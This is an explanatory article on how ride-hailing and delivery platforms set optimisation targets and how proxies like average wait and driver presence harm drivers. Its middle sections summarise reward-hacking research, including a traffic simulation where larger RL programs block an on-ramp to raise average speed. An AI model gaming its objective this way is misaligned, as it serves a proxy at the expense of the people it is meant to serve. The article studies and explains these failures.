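# How targets such as driver presence cause side effects on ride-hailing and delivery platforms

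## How a platform turns a business aim into a target for its software

Ride-hailing platforms use apps to connect passengers with drivers, many of whom work as independent contractors in their own cars. They include Uber and Lyft in North America, DiDi in China, and Grab and Gojek in Southeast Asia. Delivery platforms such as DoorDash work in much the same way with meals and parcels. Software makes nearly all the decisions about who gets which job, because people could not make them fast enough. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lyft's system handles hundreds of millions of matches a year.

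A platform's software needs a numerical target. Managers may want rides to be reliable, but a program can only raise or lower something it can calculate, such as the average time between request and pickup. That number only partly matches the aim. Software that improves it can worsen things it leaves out, such as drivers' earnings, road safety, traffic or the service that some neighbourhoods get. These side effects start with how a company builds its target, and a single ride request involves most of the steps where it does so.

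### One request, from quote to payment

When a passenger opens the app and enters a destination, they see a price and an arrival time, both of which depend on forecasts. Uber estimates arrival times with a deep-learning traffic model called DeepETT, which produces more than two million forecasts a second. Other Uber models predict how many requests will come, where and when. Demand is hardest to predict for rare events such as New Year's Eve, because the company has few past examples to learn from. The price may rise for a while when drivers are very scarce.

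Once the passenger confirms, the system lists the drivers who could take the trip. Grab starts with available drivers inside a set radius, shortens the list by estimated arrival time and then runs fraud checks. Local rules shorten the list further. Jakarta restricts cars by odd and even number plates, so Grab considers only cars allowed on the route that day.

The next step is to score each pairing of a request with a driver. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DiDi, describes the usual industry method. Machine-learning models predict how likely the driver is to accept, and how likely the passenger or the driver is to cancel afterwards. A formula written by the company's staff then combines these predictions into a single score. At Lyft, the score depends on predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and how fully the driver's time is used, among other things, according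 to *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026). Someone at the company has to decide how many extra minutes of driving to a pickup a better chance of acceptance is worth, because no dataset contains the answer.

The next step is assigning drivers to riders. In its early days, Uber immediately gave each passenger the closest free driver. Platforms now tend to collect requests for a few seconds and match them as a batch. Azagirre and colleagues show why with a small example. Rider 1 is three minutes from Driver A and two minutes from Driver B. Rider 2 appears a minute later, ten minutes from A and five from B. If the software has already given B to Rider 1, A must drive to Rider 2, and the pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. If it considers both requests together, it can send A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, and the pickups take 3 + 5 = 8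 minutes.

In a real batch, the software gives each possible pairing of rider *i* and driver *j* a score, *w*(*i*, *j*), and picks the set of pairs with the largest total score. Each rider gets at most one driver, and each driver at most one rider, though shared rides complicate this. Standard methods solve the problem in seconds.

With batching, a passenger who requests a ride waits first to be assigned a driver (the matching wait) and then for the driver to arrive (the pickup wait). A platform that collects requests for longer lengthens the matching wait in the hope of shortening the pickup wait.

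The chosen driver can still refuse. At Lyft, an offer expires after a fixed time, such as ten or twenty seconds, and the request goes back into a later batch. Lyft has been moving towards offering one request to several drivers at once. The system can then give the ride to the first driver to accept, or wait for all the replies and choose the highest-scoring driver who accepted. In Ekbatani and colleagues' simulations on Lyft data, giving the ride to the first driver to accept was faster and completed more matches, while waiting gave better individual matches. The simulations assume that drivers would accept offers as often as they did before, but this may change once drivers know they are competing for the same ride.

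The pickup, trip, payment and perhaps a rating follow. The platform records who accepted, who cancelled and what the trip earned, and uses these records to train the models that handle later requests.

### Terms for describing a target

| Term | Meaning | Ride-hailing example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The quantity that a system's builders design it to make as large or as small as possible | The total score of all matches in a batch |
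| Constraint | A condition that every solution must meet, whatever it does to the objective | No driver gets two separate requests at once |
| Threshold target | A target that counts only whether a result met a limit | Pickup within 15 minutes: waits of 16 and 60 minutes are equal failures |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity used in place of the aim that people actually have | Average waiting time, in place of reliability |
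| Side effect | A change, usually a harm, in something the objective does not count | Drivers sit idle for longer while the software minimises passengers' waits |
| Driver presence | The number of drivers, or driver-hours, available for work in an area at a given time | Forty free drivers near a station at 6 pm |
| Utilisation | The share of drivers' logged-in time spent on trips | 30 minutes with passengers in an hour is 50%; adding 10 minutes of driving to pickups makes it 67% |

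A platform can often treat the same concern as part of the objective or as a constraint. For example, it can lower the score for matching a driver with a trip as the distance to the pickup grows, so a valuable enough trip can still outweigh the distance. Or it can rule out all matches beyond a certain radius, however valuable the trip.

### Lyft's matching system

Lyft began to rebuild its matching software in early 2020, when the pandemic upset the balance between passengers and drivers. Sending the closest driver works badly when drivers are scarce, because the closest one may be far away. Long drives to pickups leave fewer drivers free, so the next pickup takes even longer. Economists call this a wild goose chase. Closest-driver matching also ignores whether a trip will leave the driver at an airport that is short of drivers or in a suburb with few passengers.

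The new system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward over time. In Lyft's version, the reward is an amount of money for a matched trip and zero when a driver stays idle.

The central estimate is the value of a driver's position, meaning the money an average driver at that place and time will go on to earn in the following hours. Suppose one driver logs on in Oakland at 7 am and earns $300 before stopping, while another starts at the same place and time and earns $150. If those two were the only evidence, the value of Oakland at 7 am would be $225. The system then scores a possible trip by how much it would improve the driver's prospects:

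score = *r* + (1 − *p*) × (γᵈ × *V*(destination) − *V*(current position))

Here *r* is the expected fare, *p* is the probability of a cancellation and *V* is the value of a position. The factor γ, raised to the power of the trip's duration *d*, makes later earnings count for less.

In an invented example that ignores cancellations and discounting, a driver is in a spot worth $100. One request would pay $25 and end in a suburb worth $80, so it scores 25 + 80 − 100 = $5. Another would pay $18 and end downtown, in a spot worth $95, so it scores 18 + 95 − 100 = $13. The software chooses the second trip, even though it pays less. It uses the same calculation to choose between drivers. If two drivers are equally close to a passenger, the one in the less valuable spot gains more from the trip and tends to get it, while the other stays where demand is likely.

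After each match, the program moves its estimated value for the driver's position a small part of the way towards the fare plus the value of the destination. In the downtown example, the estimate was $100 and the sum was $113, so moving one tenth of the way would raise the estimate to $101.30. Each interval of about four seconds that a driver spends idle lowers the estimate slightly. Over New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers ran short, the estimates climbed well above those of the previous week and then fell again.

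*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in dispatch systems like Lyft's, the learned values serve as scores, which a conventional solver uses to assign drivers. Lyft's staff decided that these values should measure money. Azagirre and colleagues describe the reward as the driver's earnings, but their formula uses the trip fare, which can differ from earnings where a platform keeps part of what passengers pay.

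Lyft tested the new matching system with a switchback experiment, turning it on and off for whole regions at a time. Splitting passengers between the new and old matching would have hidden the difference, because both groups draw on the same drivers and a better spread of drivers would help everyone. Lyft randomized the order within each pair of on and off periods, then reversed the first week's schedule in the second week. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours.

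During the experiment, which covered all the cities on the platform in 2021, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Passengers cancelled 3% less often, and the share of completed rides rated five stars rose by 1%. Using its internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it adopted the system everywhere that year. Sébastien Martin, a co-author, told Kellogg Insight in *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023) that "there is literally no downside".

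The evidence is good for passengers, if one accepts a company's account of its own experiment, but weaker for drivers. Although the system scores trips by estimated earnings, Azagirre and colleagues report no measured change in drivers' earnings. They only infer that more rides meant more opportunities to earn. Martin's interview mentions a corresponding rise in earnings but gives no separate figure. The experiment compared periods of a few hours, so it could not show how drivers would respond over months, for instance by working longer or signing up in greater numbers.

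Other companies have reported small gains for drivers. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports that a comparable system at DiDi raised total driver income by over 1.3%. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports a 0.52% rise in driver earnings and 2.2% fewer passenger cancellations, from a system now running in more than 400 cities. The older matching software was already good, and even small gains are worthwhile across millions of trips. But none of these figures shows how the gains were spread among drivers, and some drivers could have lost income while the total or average rose.

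### Several goals at once

Lyft's system values a match in dollars. Gojek, an Indonesian company that runs motorcycle taxis, cars and deliveries, chose a different approach after problems with a single model. In *How we use Machine Learning to match Drivers & Riders*, Richens describes Gojek's first machine-learning model, which ranked drivers for each order. The company retrained it on the assignments that the model had produced. The model increasingly favoured drivers who were likely to accept, even if that meant longer pickup times. It also kept moving some drivers down the list.

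Gojek replaced it with a system called Jaeger, in which separate models rank drivers on different measures, such as how likely they are to accept or complete an order. Jaeger combines the rankings by goal programming, a method that typically sets a desired level for each goal and looks for the solution that falls short of those levels by the least. Staff can change the balance by place, time of day or type of customer. Richens writes that they can trade market efficiency against fairness to drivers "with a simple config change".

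An advantage of this arrangement is that the trade-off is a setting that people inside the company can see and debate. It does not help drivers, because Richens publishes neither the weights nor the definition of fairness. Gojek credits Jaeger with over a million additional trips within weeks of its launch, but does not say who received them.

DiDi has recently taken the opposite approach and let a model learn the scoring. Liu and colleagues' GenMatch replaces the predictions, the hand-written formula and the solver with one model. Its main training examples are pairings that ended in a completed trip, so people now choose what counts as success instead of writing the formula. In live tests in three cities outside China, a version that improved only the predictions cut average pickup time by 4.85% and raised the completion ratio by 1.93%. The full system raised the completion ratio by 3.86%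 but cut pickup time by only 1.84%, which is roughly what one would expect of a model trained on completed trips. Driver income rose by 2.99%. However, the tests switched systems every hour, and Lyft's measures needed two to three hours to settle, so these numbers may not include slower effects on where drivers end up.

### From reliable rides to drivers nearby

Whatever the method, a platform arrives at its target through a chain of substitutions. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* describes the first one. To "help keep rides reliable", the company pairs riders and drivers in a way that reduces the average wait, so it uses waiting time as the measure of reliability.

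Average waiting time leaves out much of what makes a ride reliable. Someone who waits three minutes for a driver who then cancels has not had a reliable ride. Someone who gets no car at all may have no waiting time to record, which is why Lyft counts unfilled requests separately. An average also hides extremes. If ten people wait three minutes each and an eleventh waits thirty, the average is about five and a half minutes, and the eleventh person may live at the edge of town.

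A company still cannot change waiting time directly. The most dependable way to reduce it is to have more free drivers close to where requests will come. DoorDash generally raises couriers' pay at busy times to make sure there are enough of them, as Sajin (2021) explains in *Managing Supply and Demand Balance Through Machine Learning*. Grab shows its drivers a map of demand to draw them out of crowded areas, according to *Understanding Supply & Demand in Ride-hailing Through the Lens of Data*. Lyft's matching software does something similar through the trips it assigns to drivers.

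A target for driver presence doesn't account for the time drivers spend waiting. Uber says on its own page that drivers earn more when they have less downtime between trips, and a driver who is free and nearby is in downtime. The average passenger wait doesn't measure that downtime or the road space the car takes up in the meantime.

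## Why maximising a proxy can harm what it leaves out

A target that leaves out drivers' waiting time does not always lengthen it. Software that cuts wasted driving can shorten passengers' waits and also give drivers more paid trips. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when an omission does cause harm. The paper is about AI systems in general, but its model fits any software that keeps optimising the same measure.

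### A model of an incomplete target

In the model, a person relies on a machine to change the world. The person cares about several attributes of the world, such as short waits, drivers' earnings and safe roads. Each is measured by a number, and higher is always better. The person's utility function, *U*, combines these numbers into one measure of how good things are. The attributes compete for limited resources such as time, money or road space, so the machine cannot keep raising all of them for ever. Each attribute also cannot fall below a minimum.

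The person cannot list everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy that depends on only some of it. The machine then raises the proxy step by step until it can go no higher.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the machine would not have settled yet.

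This outcome is not always bad, because the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which it is bad:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

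Under these conditions, maximising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to any level, however low, as long as the omitted attribute has enough room to fall. This holds for every starting point, every method of optimisation, and every incomplete proxy that is continuous and increases with each of its attributes.

The proof extends the earlier argument. The person accepts only states at or above some minimum level of utility, and one of these acceptable states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state scores higher than any acceptable state, so a machine that keeps raising the score must eventually reach an unacceptable one.

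The first condition typically holds under diminishing returns, when each extra unit of resource put into an attribute adds less than the one before, and eventually almost nothing.

### An example with two attributes

Suppose a platform splits $100,000 a week between bonuses that bring more drivers into a district and pay for the time drivers spend waiting. Both have diminishing returns. Spending *x* thousand dollars on bonuses and *y* thousand on waiting pay is worth √*x* + √*y* to the platform. But its software maximises only driver presence, which rises with *x*.

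| Bonuses for driver presence ($000) | Waiting pay ($000) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the proxy works well, and moving $40,000 into bonuses raises the value from 12.6 to 14.1. Past the halfway point the value falls, but driver presence keeps rising, so the software's score doesn't show the turning point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their example of a system that recommends online content. Utility rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

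The value in the table falls no lower than 10.0 because waiting pay cannot go below zero. If a law required the company to spend at least $40,000 on waiting pay, the software would stop at 60 and 40, where the value is still 14.1 after rounding. A high enough minimum can therefore prevent most of the harm without changing the objective.

Real platforms have a partial minimum of this kind, because drivers who earn too little stop logging in. The harm then shows up in the target as lower driver presence. But this may happen late, and a company that can easily recruit new drivers may hardly notice.

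The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, and a platform may stop long before reaching it. Lyft's new matching system both reduced unfilled requests and improved ratings, which is possible while there is still waste to remove. The theorem does not cover threshold targets either. Once a pickup is certain to arrive within 15 minutes, making it faster does not raise the score, so maximising the score does not require taking more resources from elsewhere.

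### Two remedies and what they assume

One remedy in the paper is to stop the machine from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. In the example, the software could not change waiting pay and could raise bonuses only with money that would otherwise go unspent. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. This is difficult because someone has to hold every omitted attribute steady, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that there are probably many, some of them unknown.

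The other remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the machine destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the person's best choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that whatever it takes from omitted attributes goes into the proxy.

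The person can then choose the attributes where an extra unit of resource would currently add the most utility. When the company in the example spends 10 on bonuses and 90 on waiting pay, another $1,000 adds about 0.15 to the value if spent on bonuses and 0.05 if spent on waiting pay, so driver presence is the right target at that point. At 50 and 50 the two gains are equal, and the company should stop. With both remedies in place, the process converges on the best possible state.

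A real platform may not meet these assumptions. It may not detect the harm, since its records do not include drivers' fuel costs or their earnings on rival apps. It may also react too slowly. The second remedy works only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the person reviews it, but matching software makes millions of decisions between reviews, and drivers may take months to respond to a change. Software can also waste drivers' time without helping anyone, which violates the efficiency assumption.

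Above all, the model assumes that whoever adjusts the target wants to prevent the harm. A company that profits from shorter customer waits and does not pay drivers for idle time may have little reason to prevent it.

### Side effects, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is the usual reference for the difference between side effects and reward hacking. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarise it, negative side effects arise when designers leave out something that seemed irrelevant but turns out to matter. Reward hacking occurs when the optimisation exploits a loophole in how the designers specified the reward.

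When software lowers the average wait by keeping more drivers free, the drivers' extra idle time is a side effect, because passengers do get faster rides. Turning away everyone who is far from a driver would also lower the recorded average, but that would be reward hacking, since nobody would get a faster ride. The section on San Francisco data and DiDi covers reward hacking in ride matching.

Both problems are related to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) words it as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". The paper describes an imperfect reward with a simple formula:

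reward = α × *q* + (1 − α) × *s*

Here *q* is true quality, *s* is a feature that people happened to favour in past choices but that has no connection with quality, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on true quality. Suppose α is 0.6. An option that scores 8 on quality and 2 on the misleading feature gets a reward of 5.6. Another that scores 5 on quality and 9 on the misleading feature gets 6.6, so the software picks the worse option. The more options it can search, the more likely it is to find one whose misleading feature makes up for its lower quality.

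When drivers sit idle as a side effect, the average wait is still a fair measure of how quickly passengers get rides, but not of how well the service works for everyone. The average no longer measures even how quickly people get rides if the software turns passengers away.

### The blocked on-ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how this problem changes as the software becomes more capable. In one of their simulations, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving. A program trained by reinforcement learning controls how much each of the others speeds up or slows down. The program observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

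The true goal was a short average commute, but Pan and colleagues trained the program to maximise the average speed of all the cars. These goals seem nearly equivalent, since people get home sooner when traffic moves faster. Programs with small neural networks behaved sensibly and merged onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

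An invented example shows why this raises the average speed. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, everyone slows to 20 metres per second, so the average is 20. If they stay on the ramp, the other 18 can travel at 25, and the average rises by an eighth to (18 × 25 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 22.5, even though two cars never arrive.

As the networks grew, the true reward dropped sharply rather than gradually, at the size where the program switched from merging to blocking. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A company that tested only smaller versions of such a program would have had little warning of the drop.

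Greater capability did not always cause harm. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in a video game. Five of the nine led to a drop in the true reward, four of them through a phase transition. Among the four traffic proxies, one that gave too little weight to smooth driving did no harm, but one that measured speed only near the merge did. Pan and colleagues compare the merge proxy to a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

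They also tried to detect the bad programs automatically by comparing each program's actions with those of a trusted one. For the average-speed proxy, the best of the three detectors they report would rank a random bad program as more suspicious than a random acceptable one 71% of the time. The other two would do so 53% and 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

The experiment is evidence about how optimisation can go wrong, not how often it does on real roads. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies because they were faulty, and a real traffic authority would probably notice a blocked ramp, although idle drivers spread across a city are harder to see.

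### Later work on the traffic problem

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to the traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* with a more precise definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, which here is a model of human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does.

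Average speed meets this definition of a reasonable proxy. When people drive normally, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. But human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so normal driving provides no evidence about whether the correlation holds when someone does. The optimised program produced such a situation, and the correlation broke down.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy when the program reaches situations that are rare under the base policy. In the traffic simulation, where the true reward is the total commute time with a minus sign, they obtained these median results:

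| What guided the cars | True reward, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Average speed with the penalty | −1.15 |
| The true reward itself | −0.93 |

Maximising average speed alone was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving. With the penalty, training on the same faulty proxy did about twice as well as ordinary driving and nearly as well as training on the true reward.

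According to the theory, the strength of the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. A correlation of 0.6 gives a factor of 0.8, and 0.95 gives about 0.3. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty, so the program can safely move further from normal behaviour.

The results in the table are somewhat flattering, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also found that the program still entered some situations the base policy never reached. Their alternative was to train programs to do well under the worst true reward consistent with the observed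 correlation. In traffic and the other test settings, this improved the worst-case results while keeping the true reward competitive. One version of the method, which assumed that the designer already knew which features mattered, lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on a feature missing from training.

For a ride-hailing platform, the natural base policy would be its existing matching system. Staying close to it would guard against sudden failures like the blocked ramp, but would not help drivers whom the system already treats badly.

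A more direct fix is to add the missing quantity to the objective. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for ramp meters, the traffic signals that control how quickly cars enter a highway. Its reward rises with speed on the highway and falls as the queue on the ramp grows, with a further, heavily weighted penalty once the queue fills 90% of the ramp. These penalties discourage overflowing queues but do not rule them out, and the designers could add them only because they already knew that queues mattered.

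Designers who do not know what they have missed can ask people to compare outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) keeps the hand-written formula and learns a correction from these comparisons. Correcting the score for only a few situations may be enough, as it might be for a car parked on a ramp.

Asking a language model to write the formula is less reliable. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on three tasks, including controlling a car on a highway. Even when they described the goal in great detail, the formula often matched it no better than one written without any description. They got better results by training a reward model, which learns to score outcomes from comparisons between them. Because all the outcomes were imaginary, they could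 train it without first running a program with a badly specified goal on the road.

### Whose goals the target serves

All these repairs depend on the designer wanting to fix the problem. The traffic experiment met this condition by design, since its true goal included the commutes of the people stuck on the ramp, but a company may have no such goal.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on anyone else, while a socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

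They illustrate the difference with an invented developer, Mark, whose software maximises the time people spend on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, the software has failed to serve his goals, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on, the same software, with the same effects, is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

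The same applies to a platform that keeps too many drivers waiting. If its managers wanted drivers to earn well and did not foresee the problem, better forecasts or a better objective may solve it. If they knew about the problem and kept the target because fast pickups attract passengers, more accurate software could make things worse for drivers. In that case, outside pressure such as a law or a strike is more likely to help. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right from the idle drivers alone. They need evidence about what the company knew and what it did next.

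Social alignment depends on externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. Extra traffic that delays a bus is a clear example. Drivers' idle time is harder to classify, because drivers choose to log in. But each new driver can reduce the earnings of those already working, and Korinek and Balwit count losses through lower wages as externalities. In their view, a company need not eliminate every externality, because some harms may be worth accepting for a large enough benefit, if society would make the same trade-off.

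People often disagree about such balances. Korinek and Balwit respond that a system should at least respect preferences nearly everyone shares, such as saving lives. This would rule out a delivery target that makes couriers ride dangerously, but it would not settle how many minutes of a driver's time a passenger's minute is worth.

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that mathematics cannot settle such questions. They distinguish uncertainty about values, which more information could reduce, from cases where no agreed standard exists yet. A platform can learn from its data how much passengers would pay to wait one minute less, but not whether drivers should bear the burden of that shorter wait, because people with different interests and unequal power have to work that out between them. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give everyone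 affected a way to object, and to treat objections as a reason to change the system.

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that engineers have to decide what belongs inside the system they are modelling before they can write any formula. A model of a ride-hailing market that contains only passengers and drivers has already left out cyclists and people on buses. Andrus and colleagues also criticise the belief that technology alone can solve social problems, and want researchers to start by asking whether a technical solution is worth building.

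These objections are persuasive about which goals to choose, but they don't affect the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *U* can stand for the interests of a company, its drivers or a whole city, and in each case the theorem gives the conditions under which leaving something out of the target becomes harmful. People who disagree about how much drivers' time is worth can still agree that shorter waits use more of it, that the target omits it and that nothing limits how much of it is lost.

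The criticism applies more strongly to the remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also want people to keep revising the objective, but their model assumes one person who knows what matters and can change the target at will. On a ride-hailing platform, the person who can change the target works for the company, while the people who know most about the harm may be drivers who have no say in the target.

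## Uber and Lyft: more waiting drivers for shorter waits

In the prospectus for its first public share sale, Uber (2019) reported that passengers waited an average of five minutes for a driver in the last quarter of 2018. It said it aimed to offer everyone a trip "within a few minutes of tapping a button". It also described a cycle of growth in which each new service attracts more users and keeps existing ones more active, which increases the network's "scale and liquidity" and makes it more valuable to everyone on it.

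Liquidity here means how quickly a passenger or driver can find a match. To keep waits short, a platform needs free drivers nearby before it knows exactly where requests will come from. Drivers are usually paid for trips and not for waiting, so an extra idle driver costs the company little. New York City is an exception because its pay rule takes account of how busy drivers are.

### How platforms get drivers onto the road

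Uber and Lyft cannot order independent contractors to work at a certain time, so they rely on money and information. Uber's prospectus describes payments on top of the driver's share of the fare, such as bonuses for completing a certain number of trips within a set period. A driver who is two trips short of a bonus has a reason to stay online even when requests are slow. Uber also paid existing drivers to recruit new ones. Some incentives were so large that drivers received more from Uber than it earned from their work, and Uber's accounts had a separate category for these drivers.

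Surge pricing raises fares, and usually drivers' pay, in areas where requests outnumber free drivers. It discourages some passengers and draws drivers towards those areas, which the driver app marks on a heat map. The companies also try to keep drivers from logging off. Noam Scheiber reported in the *New York Times* in 2017 that when Uber drivers tried to do so, the app often showed them how close they were to an earnings target.

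Surge pricing is meant to increase driver presence, but it can temporarily reduce it. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) describes drivers who switch off the app while driving towards a surge, to avoid cheaper requests on the way. Others go offline near a stadium shortly before a game ends, because they expect the price to rise. The paper proposes prices that change smoothly between neighbouring areas and over time, and reflect how much work a driver can expect at the destination. In the paper's model, drivers then do best by accepting every trip they are offered. But the model assumes that the platform knows future supply and demand, which no real platform does.

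A company can also improve availability by moving the drivers it already has. Kellogg Insight's *2 Ways to Improve Rideshares for Drivers and Customers* (2021) describes software that tells drivers whether to stay put or go elsewhere after a trip, to maximize the chance that a driver is nearby when a passenger requests a ride. In simulations based on three weeks of DiDi data from a Chinese city, about 30% of requests went unfilled when drivers followed a simple rule of thumb, and 20% when they followed the software. In the evening rush hour, 33% went unfilled with the software, but this fell to 14% after the researchers made it forecast traffic and requests. Better positioning can improve availability only so far, after which a platform needs more drivers.

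### Twenty drivers or forty

A hypothetical district gets 60 ride requests an hour. Each trip takes 15 minutes and pays the driver $8, so 15 drivers are carrying passengers at any moment, and together the drivers earn $480 an hour. The table shows what happens as more drivers log on.

| | 20 drivers | 40 drivers | 60 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying passengers | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Idle | 5 | 25 | 45 |
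| Utilisation, not counting pickups | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Average pickup wait | 6 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Earnings per driver-hour | $24 | $12 | $8 |

The pickup waits come from a square-root relation. If idle cars are scattered evenly over an area, quadrupling their number halves the typical distance from a passenger to the nearest one. Pickup time is then proportional to 1/√*I*, where *I* is the number of idle cars. Going from 5 idle cars to 25 divides the wait by √5, or about 2.24, so a 6-minute wait falls to roughly 2.7 minutes.

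The first 20 extra drivers save each passenger 3.3 minutes, and the next 20 save only 0.7. Each group uses 20 hours of drivers' time. Across 60 passengers, the first group saves a little over three hours of waiting, and the second saves about 41 minutes. Software that scores only the average wait would treat both changes as improvements.

The table leaves out the time drivers spend on the way to passengers. Sixty pickups of six minutes each take up six drivers, so the first column should show 26 drivers instead of 20. With 25 idle cars, pickups are shorter and take up fewer than three drivers, for a total of about 43. Counting this time, earnings fall from about $18.50 an hour to $11.25, a drop of 39% instead of 50%, because shorter pickups make up for some of the time drivers lose by waiting.

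The square-root relation is also weaker on real streets, because one-way streets and slow side roads mean that halving the distance does not always halve the time. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) used Uber data from Manhattan to estimate that a 1% increase in idle drivers shortens pickups by between 0.25% and 0.5%. The square-root relation corresponds to the upper figure. At the lower figure, five times as many idle cars would cut a six-minute pickup only to four minutes.

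For simplicity, the example also assumes that cars are evenly spread and that drivers have no running costs, use only one app and keep working however little they earn. It fixes demand at 60 requests an hour, an assumption that a defender of the platform would object to.

### If shorter waits bring more passengers

The objection is that a faster service attracts more requests, which give the extra drivers work. If requests doubled along with drivers, to 120 an hour, 30 of the 40 drivers would be carrying passengers and each driver would still earn $24. Ten cars would be idle instead of five, so pickups would take 4.2 minutes instead of six. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it is a real advantage of a large network.

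But this works only if cutting the wait by a few minutes doubles demand. Otherwise, hourly earnings fall until some drivers leave.

The best evidence on how these adjustments play out comes from Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, who studied changes to Uber's base fare in 36 US cities between June 2014 and January 2017. Uber changed fares in different cities at different times and by different amounts. This allowed Hall and colleagues to compare each city with its own past and with other cities in the same week. They found that a 10% rise in the base fare had these effects once the market had settled:

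| Outcome | Change after a 10% fare rise |
|---|---|
| Average surge multiplier | about −2% |
| Driver utilisation, not counting pickups | about −7% |
| Median passenger wait | about −6% |
| Completed trips | about −2.5% |
| Drivers' gross hourly earnings | +0.7%, not clearly different from zero |

Drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6% in the first week. Drivers then worked more hours, passengers took fewer trips at the higher price, and each driver spent more time waiting. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings were not clearly different from before the change. The 10% higher fare, 2% less surge and 7% less utilisation nearly cancel out (1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 1.00).

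The study supports the example's core point that when more drivers compete for a similar number of trips, each is busy for less of the hour and passengers wait less. But it also shows that the example is wrong about earnings, which did not keep falling in these cities as drivers joined, because drivers joined only while the work paid better than before. If a platform wanted 40 drivers at $12 an hour, some would log off unless it offered bonuses or they had no better option.

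The study by Hall and colleagues is a less direct test of whether shorter waits create demand, because higher fares and shorter waits arrived together and pushed demand in opposite directions. Trips fell by 2.5%, so the higher fares had the larger effect, but the separate effect of the shorter waits is unknown. Hall and colleagues point out that the drop is smaller than other research on price alone would predict, and shorter waits may be part of the reason. Their results don't suggest that demand grows in proportion to the number of drivers.

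They also argue that drivers were probably better off after fare increases, even though hourly earnings barely changed, because drivers chose to work more. Waiting costs drivers less than driving, and some run errands while they wait. Passengers were probably worse off, since the shorter waits did not make up for the higher fares. Two of the three authors were Uber employees and shareholders, and the third is married to a former employee. Their contract did not give Uber the right to review the manuscript.

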